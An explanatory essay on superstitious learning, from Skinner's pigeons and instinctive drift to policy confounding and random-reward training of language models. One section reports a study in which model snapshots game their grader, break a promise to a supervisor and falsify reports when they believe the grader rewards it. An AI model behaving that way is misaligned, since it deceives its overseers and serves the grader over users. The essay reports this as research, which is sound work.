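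Four of the experiments tested accidental reward. In one, to make it likely that food would coincide with a particular movement, Timberlake and Lucas first trained two pigeons to peck the wall for food and two to turn in circles for it. They then delivered food every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. By Skinner's reasoning, food should have kept arriving during the movement each bird had just learned. Instead, pecking and turning both declined quickly, and all four birds ended up stepping and bobbing in much the same way. The observer did not know which bird had learned which movement. The training still had some effect, as the birds trained to turn walked about more and stood still to one side of the hopper more often.

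Another experiment repeated the procedure Skinner had used on his hopping bird. Four pigeons received no food for 12 sessions, and by the end they stood still for nearly the whole session. When free food returned, they went back to their old behaviour at the wall. Timberlake and Lucas thought the new habit Skinner's bird developed might have been just another part of pigeons' food-related behaviour.

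They then made food depend on the behavior, delivering it as soon as a bird had stayed near the hopper for three seconds. With the feeding rate held constant, this did not consistently change how much time birds spent at the wall. If accidental rewards had been maintaining the habit, dependable rewards should have strengthened it.

The opposite arrangement withheld food from birds that stayed near the hopper. All four birds still developed the wall behaviour at first, and one persisted with it. The other three did it less as training went on, so real consequences did affect their behaviour. But they replaced it with standing to one side of the hopper, or circling and bobbing towards the middle of the cage, which other birds had already done when given free food.

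### From pecking to foraging

Stimulus substitution predicts that birds expecting grain will peck, so the absence of pecking was a problem for it. Timberlake and Lucas shortened access to food to two seconds, which might have kept the birds closer to the hopper, but still saw almost no pecking. When they tried a different breed, one bird in four pecked persistently. Over 50 sessions with the original breed, two birds in four eventually pecked in about a fifth of the observations. Other laboratories had found that pecking was more common with short intervals between feedings. The disagreement over pecking probably reflects differences in breed, timing and length of training.

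Timberlake and Lucas proposed that free food activates a behaviour system, a set of movements and sensitivities that evolved together for a task such as feeding. The surroundings and the time until the next meal determine which part of the system appears. A wild pigeon that has just eaten at one spot often moves on and searches nearby, which would explain the circling. In other experiments, pigeons that received water at timed intervals stayed by the source instead of circling away. This also fits the proposal, because water is not usually scattered like seed.

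To test the idea, Timberlake and Lucas moved the hopper to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds then circled it with their heads down, like pigeons looking for grain on the ground. One went mostly to a side wall, and the last did some of each. The behaviour at the wall remained harder to explain, and they could only point out that young pigeons also step, bump and bob when they beg for food.

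A system with so many parts can fit almost any movement after the fact. Comparing species is a better test, because each species should fall back on its own way of finding food. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which ring-necked doves behaved much like pigeons, whereas chickens almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor. Fernandez and Timberlake ran that experiment, so the support comes from researchers who already hold this view.

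### Animals that gave up food

Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals from 38 species for shows and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes their attempt to train chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds to earn food. More than half began to scratch vigorously at the platform, so the Brelands marketed the act as a dancing chicken. One bird could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a working day of about three hours. The Brelands admitted that accidental reward might explain this case.

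It can't easily explain how their pigs behaved. A pig earned food by carrying large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first it worked fast. After some weeks or months it began to drop each coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and start again. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and did not earn enough to eat. Greater hunger made the problem worse. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together instead, as if washing food.

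The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". The animals had all learned a faster way to get food, but drifted towards movements that their species use in feeding. These movements delayed or prevented the reward, so the reward should have worked against them. The evidence is trainers' accounts of selected failures, mostly without counts, but the problem recurred in one pig after another.

### What accidental reward may still explain

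How uniform the birds look depends partly on how finely an observer divides their behaviour. Timberlake and Lucas counted stepping, bumping, scratching and bobbing at the hopper wall as one category. Within that category, some birds scratched more and others swung their necks more. Timberlake and Lucas acknowledged that these individual styles were consistent with Skinner's report. Perhaps feeding habits produce the general pattern and accidental rewards shape the details.

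A stronger version of this compromise says that inborn tendencies start a behaviour and accidental rewards keep it going. Timberlake and Lucas reasoned that birds would then start out alike and become less alike as they received different accidental rewards. They had the impression that the birds instead started out more varied and became more alike, though they did not measure this precisely.

Experiments on key pecking support Skinner's account better. Neuringer (1970) found in *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements* that three earned rewards can start superstitious pecking. Gleeson, Lattal and Williams (1989) reproduced this in *Superstitious Conditioning* with pigeons that had never been in an experiment. But pigeons are already inclined to peck, above all at a lit key near a source of food, so these experiments don't separate the two accounts. Giving three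 rewards for a movement unrelated to feeding, such as preening, would be more informative.

Staddon and Simmelhag also objected that the accidental-reward explanation implies an animal can't distinguish the effects of its own behaviour from coincidence, even after hundreds of feedings. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe tested this with six pigeons in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023). Each pigeon pecked a lit key until either a peck or a timer triggered an event. It then chose between two side keys, one correct if its peck had caused the event and the other correct if the timer had. The pigeons were fairly accurate when the event was the light going out, but close to chance when it was food.

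A pigeon may well be unable to tell whether it earned its food, which weakens Staddon and Simmelhag's objection. Eating for three seconds may also have disrupted its memory of what came before. The pigeons showed no general bias towards the key that meant they had caused the event, and their errors mostly reflected a preference for the right-hand key. Gomes-Ng and colleagues concluded that not knowing the cause does not by itself make a pigeon superstitious.

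### Free rewards for people

Students seldom develop lasting rituals in experiments with free rewards. In the lever experiment, three of 20 did. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a later study by Rey and colleagues in which three of nine students temporarily responded more when rewards came on a timer, but the effect did not recur in the same students. The contingency across the study was −0.55 rather than zero, so the students' responses coincided with rewards by chance less often than the schedule might suggest.

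Therapists have in effect tested this on a much larger scale, because they often deliver attention, treats or breaks on a timed schedule to reduce self-injury and other harmful behaviour. If accidental rewards strongly reinforced behaviour, this treatment should sometimes maintain the behaviour it is meant to reduce. Ingvarsson and Fernandez found that the treatment generally works, and that this side effect is rare and quickly reversed. In some studies, however, therapists withheld the reward immediately after the harmful behaviour, which prevented the accidental pairings that could have maintained it.

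Coincidence seems to have more effect when people are looking for a rule. In *The formation of superstitions in an uncontrollable environment*, volunteers tried to find patterns of key presses that earned rewards, although the outcomes did not depend on what they pressed. They tended to repeat a pattern after a reward and change it after a failure. Those who received many rewards settled on a few patterns and felt more in control. This looks very much like Skinner's feedback loop, except that the task had led volunteers to expect that some patterns would work.

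Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, gave monkeys one set of pictures with a hidden ranking, where choosing the higher-ranked picture earned a reward, and another set with random rewards. The monkeys came to treat the second set as ranked too. According to Gomes-Ng and colleagues, Jin's team suggested that such behaviour may carry over from experience with rewards that do depend on what the animal does. If so, the monkeys brought the habit of ranking to the second set, where the random rewards favoured no particular ranking.

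### The prediction for trained systems

Staddon and Simmelhag's general claim is that variation comes from the learner and selection only sharpens it. Only part of this applies to a trained program. The prospect of food makes a pigeon peck, whether or not food has ever strengthened its pecking. A language model in ordinary training is not shown its reward, so the prospect of reward can't prompt its behaviour in the same way. But the outcome still depends on what the learner was already likely to do. Noncontingent reward should therefore amplify behaviour that was already common (in a language model, usually habits from pretraining), and in the same direction across runs.

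Coincidental reward can also lead a model to settle on the method it already favored, so a single run does little to distinguish the two explanations, and the test needs many runs. Suppose 100 copies of a model start out solving a problem by algebra 70% of the time and by geometry 30% of the time. If each copy locks onto a method by chance, as in the two-action model, about 70 will end up using algebra and 30 geometry. If training amplifies the existing preference, nearly all 100 will end up using algebra.

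What a learner does most at the start is not always what it is most disposed to do. In its first week, the inexperienced pigeon most often put its head in the hopper, but it later settled on a different behaviour. A trained model could likewise end up with a behaviour that was rare at first, and its early rarity alone would not show that coincidence had produced it. Whether separate runs ended up with the same behaviour would be stronger evidence.

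## The view that false beliefs survive because they are never tested

Accidental reward and inborn tendencies explain how a false habit begins, and a third explanation concerns why it lasts. A learner that always does the same thing never sees what the alternatives would have led to, so it can keep false beliefs about them even if it draws sensible conclusions from everything it does see. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes this as a limit of passive learning. People automatically learn the consequences of the actions they take, but they can learn about other actions only by trying them, and they often have little incentive to.

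### A learner that never tries the alternative

Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B, each with a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1. It estimates each action's value as the average reward from that action so far, and it always picks the action with the higher estimate. After some rewards and some failures, its estimate for A is 0.5. It has never tried B, so its estimate for B is still the initial 0.

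The learner therefore picks A. The result changes only its value for A, which can never fall to 0 because the average still includes the earlier rewards, so it keeps picking A. The learner behaves as if A raised the chance of reward by 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, when the true contingency is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Even after a million trials, it will have a very accurate estimate of A and the same wrong estimate of B. Unlike the two-action learner that settled on its action by chance, this one makes a choice that is justified by the information it has.

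The opposite error would have corrected itself. If the learner had started by valuing B at 1, it would have tried B and soon found that B was no better than A.

Now suppose that the learner tries the action it values less on a random 5% of trials. In 100 trials it will try B about five times, and the chance that it never tries B is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Some tries will go unrewarded, so the chance that B has not yet produced a reward is higher, at about 8% after 100 trials and 0.6% after 200. After the first reward, further tries bring the learner's estimate of B towards 0.5.

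This corrects the belief but may leave the habit in place, because a learner that values both actions at 0.5 has no reason to give up A. If A also carried a small effort penalty, the learner would now drop it. Exploring can also lower the average reward. If B had given no reward, trying it 5% of the time would have reduced the average from 0.5 to 0.475, which is a reason to stop exploring once the choice seems settled.

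A language model trained with GRPO can run short of comparisons in the same way. If it opens 99% of its answers with "Good question", every answer in about 92% of groups of eight will contain the phrase, and the scores within those groups can't show whether it helps. Pigeons are a less convincing case. A bird fed at fixed times is almost certain to eat sometimes without having just performed its ritual. This may be why the birds that Timberlake and Lucas had trained to peck or turn stopped doing so once food no longer depended on it.

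### Hammurabi's river

A patient learner has more reason to explore, because it has longer to use what it discovers. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) asked which false beliefs can survive even among patient, rational people. They call any false belief a superstition, whether or not reward has strengthened a behaviour.

Their example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, a set of laws from ancient Babylon. Under its second law, a person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took the accused's house. If the accused survived, the accuser faced death and lost his house. The law seems to rest on the belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. But if people would believe that, why not simply tell them that lightning strikes criminals? That would deter crime just as well, without witnesses or judges.

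Whether a false belief survives depends on who can test it, and how often. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If he does, a witness decides whether to accuse him or an innocent person. In an example with invented numbers, a crime gains the suspect 20, a false accusation gains the witness 10, and punishment is a loss of 100. Half of the accused who jump into the river drown, whether or not they are guilty, but the witness believes that an innocent person always survives.

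| | What the witness expects | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse the culprit | −50 | −50 |
| Accuse an innocent person | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 − 50 = −40 |

Lying would actually leave the witness 10 better off, but he expects it to leave him 40 worse off, so he tells the truth. This makes crime a bad choice, because a gain of 20 doesn't make up for an even chance of losing 100.

Young people in the model commit a few crimes to see what happens. If their elders have told them that lightning strikes criminals, they find that it strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and they stop believing it. Under the river law, they find that witnesses accuse them and that crime leaves them worse off. Crime becomes rare, so a witness seldom gets a chance to try a false accusation and would probably wait a long time for another chance to profit from what he learned. Even a patient witness will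 therefore not think the experiment worthwhile. The false belief survives because testing it takes two departures from ordinary behavior, a crime and then a false accusation.

The proof shows that such a belief can last if people start out holding it firmly enough, but it need not, because the same model has another stable outcome in which suspects commit crimes and witnesses lie. The argument also fails for witnesses who control how often they get to accuse someone, such as a doctor who murders his wife and blames a stranger. Crimes committed for other reasons can undermine the belief by giving witnesses more chances to accuse people. For any given degree of patience, Fudenberg and Levine find a threshold rate of such crimes below which the belief survives. The belief could not survive if people regularly faced every possible situation, including false accusations.

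### When a false belief is cheap or easily confirmed

Exploring is also unattractive when one kind of error costs far more than the other. In *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko (2009) derived a condition under which natural selection favours treating one event as a sign of another. An animal should respond to a possible sign of danger if

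p × b > c

where p is the probability that the danger is real, b is the benefit of responding when it is, and c is the cost of responding. Say that fleeing from a rustle in the grass costs 1 and escaping a predator is worth 50. The animal should then flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 2%, even though up to 49 out of 50 flights may be wasted.

An animal with an accurate estimate of the danger would behave the same way, so wasted flights alone don't show that an animal has a false belief. But Foster and Kokko also considered animals that can't tell some signals apart. Suppose a predator causes one in ten rustles in the grass and no rustles in the trees, and the two are equally common. An animal that can't tell them apart faces an average risk of 5%, so it should flee from both. It then flees from trees that have never hidden a predator, and because it always flees, it can't learn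 the difference.

False beliefs can also survive when people observe the relevant cases but fail to count them. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, starts from a common belief among maternity nurses that a full moon brings more births. He suggests that such beliefs last because the evidence for them is rare but striking, while the evidence against them is frequent but weak.

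Suppose, again with invented figures, that the theory is that a full moon raises the chance of a hectic night from 10% to 20%, and that it actually has no effect. A hectic full-moon night is twice as likely if the theory is true, so it doubles the odds in the theory's favour. A quiet one is slightly more likely if the theory is false (90% against 80%), so it lowers those odds by a ninth. Over 100 full moons, about ten nights will be hectic and 90 quiet. A nurse who started with even odds and counted every night would end up at about 39 to 1 against the theory. A nurse who ignored the quiet nights would have ten pieces of evidence for it and none against.

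In Compte's model, the learner tracks evidence on a short scale, such as −2 to +2. Each piece of evidence it counts moves it one step, and each step multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If that factor is 3, the second nurse soon reaches +2 and believes in the full moon's effect at odds of 9 to 1. Ignoring weak evidence is usually sensible, because on such a short scale it mostly adds noise, but using the same rule for every problem causes bias when nearly all the evidence on one side is weak. More exploration would not help this nurse unless she also counted what she found. Compte expects less bias if people process evidence in large batches. Ten hectic nights out of 100 would look ordinary if the nurse considered them all together.

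### How a narrow policy creates its own misleading cue

Reinforcement learning agents usually explore a lot at first and then settle on a policy. After that, they see little except the results of that policy, and features that merely accompany it can come to predict reward. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2024) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. The agent's own behaviour creates the misleading cue, unlike the tag that set off needless web searches, which was already misleading in the training data.

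Their definition compares what the agent sees with what an experimenter would find by intervening. Policy π confounds a set of features if, for some situation and action,

R^π(features, action) ≠ R^π(do(features), action)

The left side is the reward that follows the action when the agent encounters those features while following its policy. On the right side, "do" means that an experimenter sets the features directly and considers every situation that shares them, including those the policy never reaches. A similar condition applies to predictions about what the agent will see next.

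In one test environment, a simple maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so at first it has to remember the colour. Once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can forget the signal and choose the goal from its location. When it follows these paths, it always receives 1 at the green goal. If an experimenter placed it there instead, it would receive 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

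Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and tested them in a version of the maze with a patch of ice that made them slip from one path to the other. Performance on the ice, averaged over ten runs, improved early in training and then fell as the agents committed to their routes. After slipping, they could no longer choose the correct goal. The task had not changed, and an agent could have ended up on the other path in the original maze too. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this failure from the more familiar kind, in which an agent meets new observations, rewards or rules.

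To see how the habit formed, the researchers also swapped the remembered signal from green to purple, left the rest of the network's input unchanged, and measured how much the action probabilities shifted. Before training, the swap had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect near the end of the upper path, where the agent has to choose a goal. The effect there was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared by 100,000. The network had learned to use the signal, then stopped once its own routine made the signal redundant.

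Several changes kept the habit from taking over:

- DQN, an algorithm that trains on a store of past experience, did well with and without ice when the store held 100,000 experiences. With room for only 10,000, it developed the same problem as PPO, because its recent routine had pushed out the early exploration.
- With the small store, DQN still did well if it went on choosing random actions 10% of the time.
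- PPO kept its performance on the ice when random actions replaced 20% of its choices during training.

Random actions did not always correct the error. In another environment, the agent had to pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, without being able to see whether it had the key. It learned to act as if it had the key whenever it was near the door. When Suau and colleagues started it there without the key, it failed, and adding noise to its training did not reliably prevent this. To discover the error in training, the agent would have had to miss the key and then walk all the way to the door. A single random step rarely led to this because the agent could easily correct it. The witness in Hammurabi's Babylon was in a similar position, since he could test his belief only after somebody else had departed from the usual course.

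These are tiny mazes, built to show the effect clearly. The researchers did not try to measure how common it is in realistic settings, but they cite earlier studies in which game-playing agents used a timer or background clouds as cues for their next move.

### Belief or habit

The maze agent may have had no belief about reward and only learned to go to the green goal from the upper path. New information can change behaviour that rests on a belief, but a habit may persist despite it. Psychologists test for this difference by training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unpleasant. If the rat presses less before finding out what the lever now delivers, its pressing depended on what it expected to get.

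Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, devised a comparable test for language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work, and they wanted to know whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't show this because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want.

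The researchers therefore changed the model's belief by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that presented the grader's preference as fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might then respond as if it were being tested. The documents described only what the grader rewarded, never a model acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

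They trained two copies of each model on opposite beliefs. One copy read that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used a comprehension:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops − rate when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions

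A fixed habit would give a gap near zero, because both copies would keep writing code in the same style. The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. The opposing preference is necessary because, in early trials with only one preference, models inferred that if one party liked a style, the others probably did too.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because its training had worked less well.

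Højmark and colleagues then tested four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, all without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gaps in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so a better ability to absorb documents is unlikely to explain the growth.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, but 9% of the time if it had read the reverse. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test that pressured the model to falsify reports gave a similar pattern.

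Training a model to cheat on coding tests also made it more responsive to the grader. Averaged over three opposing parties, the gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating tricks, so a habit of using those tricks would not explain the larger gaps.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that depends on beliefs about reward, at least in some models and tasks. A small gap is harder to interpret. It could mean that the behaviour is a habit, or that the model failed to recall the documents during the task, which sometimes happened even when it could answer direct questions about them. The trend during training also comes from a single run.

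The same method could be tried on a superstition, using two copies of a model that opens every answer with "Good question". One copy would read that its grader rewards the phrase but users don't want it, and the other that its grader penalises the phrase but users do want it. If only the first copy kept the phrase, its use would depend on beliefs about the grader. If both kept it and could recall what they had read, it would look more like a habit. The difference would also affect how to remove the phrase. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against unwanted behaviour may teach a model only what the grader rewards in that setting. If the phrase disappeared for this reason, it could return wherever the model expected a different grader.

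## What happens when language models are trained on random rewards

A developer can imitate Skinner's clock by tossing a coin to decide the reward for each answer a language model writes, regardless of its content. Nothing the model writes can then affect its reward, so the contingency is zero by design. The match with the pigeons is imperfect because Skinner's clock only gave food, whereas under GRPO the answers that lose the toss get a negative advantage and become less likely.

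### A coin toss that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on random rewards. The model wrote 16 answers to each practice problem, and each answer had an even chance of earning a reward of 1, whether or not it was correct. After 300 training steps, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with accurate rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

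Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding answers at random with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and the score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.001, only about one group of answers in 63 contains any reward, or roughly one group in each batch of 64 problems. When no answers were rewarded, training changed nothing, as expected.

Much of the improvement came from a behavior that Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, in which the model writes a program and then predicts its output. Before the training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. When asked for the distance between two points, for example, it produced the "output" 10.816653826391969 and correctly gave the answer as 3√13. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

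Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time. Given the overall score of 49.4%, answers without code must have been right about 28% of the time. If those two rates had stayed the same, the extra code would have raised the score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half the observed gain. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code on easier problems. Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of code directly by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its score by 15 points. Less repetition may have contributed to the gain too, since rewarding the model only for not repeating itself also improved its score.

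Code reasoning fits the definition of a superstition because the random rewards strengthened it even though it had not helped to produce them. It is an unusual superstition because it did help with what the developers wanted, unlike turning in circles or opening with "Good question".

### Models that did not improve

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from two other families, Llama and OLMo. Random rewards mostly left their scores flat or lowered them. The basic OLMo2-7B model never wrote code, so it had no coding habit to strengthen. A version with further training on example answers wrote code 98% of the time, but only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers in plain words, so strengthening its coding habit would not help.

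*Mirage or Method?* similarly concludes that a wider set of surprising results in reinforcement learning depend on whether the model was already strong on the task before training. It measures this strength as the model's chance of getting at least one right answer in several attempts.

### How clipping favours likely tokens

With random rewards, the average advantage is zero for right and wrong answers alike. If most of the rewarded answers were right, most of the unrewarded ones were too, so the rewards alone don't explain why Qwen improved. Some other part of the method must have pushed the model in a consistent direction, and Shao and colleagues propose that it was clipping.

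Clipping limits how far training can move a token's probability on the strength of one batch of answers. Let r be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, GRPO tries to increase

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and "clip" replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Shao and colleagues set ε to 0.2. In an answer with a positive advantage, a token stops getting a push upwards once r exceeds 1.2. In an answer with a negative advantage, it stops getting a push downwards once r falls below 0.8.

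None of this matters on the first update, when r is exactly 1. But training software often uses a batch of answers for several updates. Here the model wrote 1,024 answers at a time, and the software split them into eight updates. Because all tokens share the same network, the early updates can change the probability of a token in an answer that has not been used yet.

Consider one token that began with a probability of 0.8 and another that began at 0.01.

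| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Upward pushes stop above | 0.96 | 0.012 |
| Downward pushes stop below | 0.64 | 0.008 |
| Room to rise | 0.16 | 0.002 |

The likely token's probability has 80 times as much room to rise. At a starting probability of 0.85, as in Shao and colleagues' example, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1.

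Suppose that earlier updates have raised the unlikely token's probability to 0.013. If its answer won the coin toss, clipping blocks any further rise, but if its answer lost, the update can still lower the probability. The average update therefore lowers it. Below 0.008 the opposite happens, and the average update raises it. Clipping therefore pulls the probability back whenever it moves too far in either direction.

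This pull favours likely tokens because one limit is easier to reach than the other. Training changes the scores behind the probabilities, and a given change in score has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1. If no other score changes, the likely token's score must rise by 1.79 to reach the upper limit but fall by only 0.81 to reach the lower one. It therefore tends to hit the lower limit first, where the average push is upwards. For the unlikely token, the upper limit is slightly closer (0.18 against 0.23), and there the average push is downwards. The two distances are equal at a probability of 0.5, so a fair coin combined with clipping should tend to strengthen tokens above 50% and weaken those below.

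In the two-action model of Skinner's feedback loop, individual learners drifted towards one action or the other, but the average across learners never changed. Clipping can shift that average, whether rewards are random or accurate. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* connects the coin-toss result to an earlier finding that clipping's upper limit restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens that a model needs to explore. The researchers who found this proposed raising the upper limit, a method they called Clip-Higher.

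### What happened without clipping

To test their explanation, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They switched clipping off in the software, made each update large enough to use the whole batch, or made the batch small enough for one update. In the last two methods, clipping stays on but has no effect, because r is always 1.

With clipping, code reasoning, test scores and the average probability of the tokens the model wrote all rose together. Without it, training produced no reliable gain. Results with clipping simply switched off depended heavily on the random seed, with some runs reaching high scores and others getting worse. The runs with a single update per batch were much steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, which may be why they drifted less.

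Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms by training the same Qwen model on random rewards. Scores stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient without clipping, but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, which both clip. GRPO raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another, whereas Shao and colleagues had reported consistent gains with clipping.

Oertell and colleagues then tested the algorithms on a problem without language, a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. Plain REINFORCE showed no preference, while GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start. This is good evidence that GRPO favours existing tendencies, but it doesn't explain why the same bias would improve a model's mathematics in one run and damage it in another. A language model has thousands of such tendencies, though, and a run might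 strengthen a harmful one.

### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gain on MATH-500 but suspected that Qwen had seen the problems before. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. It completed none word for word on a test published in May 2025, after the model's release.

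If random rewards only help the model recall solutions it has memorized, the gain should disappear on new problems. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions. Accurate rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but the gains from such rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which the model couldn't have seen. However, each edition has only 30 problems, so getting two more right or wrong changes the score by nearly seven points.

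The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template, a set of markers that divides a conversation into turns, considerably lowered the untrained model's score. The apparent gains from training mostly restored what the model could already do without the template. Shao and colleagues similarly found that adding a passage of meaningless placeholder Latin to the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 68.8%, almost as much as training on coin tosses did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several studies of reinforcement learning on these grounds, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and argue that a trained model should at least outscore the untrained model with a better prompt.

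These objections weaken the claim that random rewards improve reasoning, but a badly chosen prompt or a memorised test doesn't explain why random rewards made the model write code more often. Clipping could also strengthen an existing tendency to recall memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for such a mechanism inside Qwen and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. However, the paper treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it needs to prove.

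### Is clipping strong enough?

Chen and colleagues accept that clipping lowers a model's entropy under random rewards, which means the model becomes more predictable and concentrates its probability on fewer answers. But in their analysis, clipping's direct contribution to the update is too small to act as a learning signal. Lower entropy also doesn't reliably raise accuracy, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer.

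They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers. This is evidence against the idea that the effect is limited to Qwen-Math and its contaminated tests. They argue that strong models suffer less from misplaced rewards. If a fair coin decides whether to reward each of 16 answers, it will reward one wrong answer on average when 14 are right, but six when only four are right. However, the coin also withholds reward from half of the right answers on average, so this argument explains limited damage more easily than a gain of 20 points.

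Shao and colleagues agree with the other group that clipping concentrates the policy on outputs that were already likely, but the two groups disagree about whether this concentration raised the test scores. The concentration matters more than the scores for the study of false habits. *Checking the Checkers*, a review published in October 2026, considers the cause of the gains unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

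### The same answers and coin tosses, but different models

The most informative later experiment kept the random rewards the same and varied the model being trained. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used two snapshots of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen material. Each snapshot wrote a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to both sets and trained both snapshots on each set, with 16 runs for every combination of snapshot and answer set.

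| Answers written by | Snapshot trained | Starting score (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier snapshot | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later snapshot | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later snapshot | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later snapshot gained more from either set of answers. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this difference by itself, because both snapshots learned from the same wrong answers with the same accidental rewards. A leaked test can't explain it either, since the problems were new.

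Luck strongly affects these averages. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. When the later snapshot instead wrote new answers as it learned, four of eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the average gain was 26.8 points. But across 12 snapshots from this stage of OLMo-2's training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points in only three of them. The flat OLMo result that Shao and colleagues reported could therefore depend on which snapshot they used, as well as on the test.

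This instability also makes the study easier to reconcile with Wu and colleagues, who saw no reliable gain on new arithmetic. A few lucky runs can reach a high score while the typical run does not improve. Picking out the lucky runs requires knowing the right answers, so a developer who did so would be using the information that the coin-flip rewards left out.

Mao and colleagues also trained a slightly later snapshot on prompts that contained no real problem. In one version, they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the problem itself with random tokens. The best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. In the other version, the whole prompt was random, and no run scored above 23% at any point. Presumably, the instruction led the model to write something like a mathematical solution, so the random rewards could strengthen mathematical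 habits, whereas without it they could strengthen only whatever the model wrote in response to gibberish. Mao and colleagues caution that the improvement may be superficial, because the model may only have learned to produce more reliably the answers it could already find.

### Luck in ordinary training

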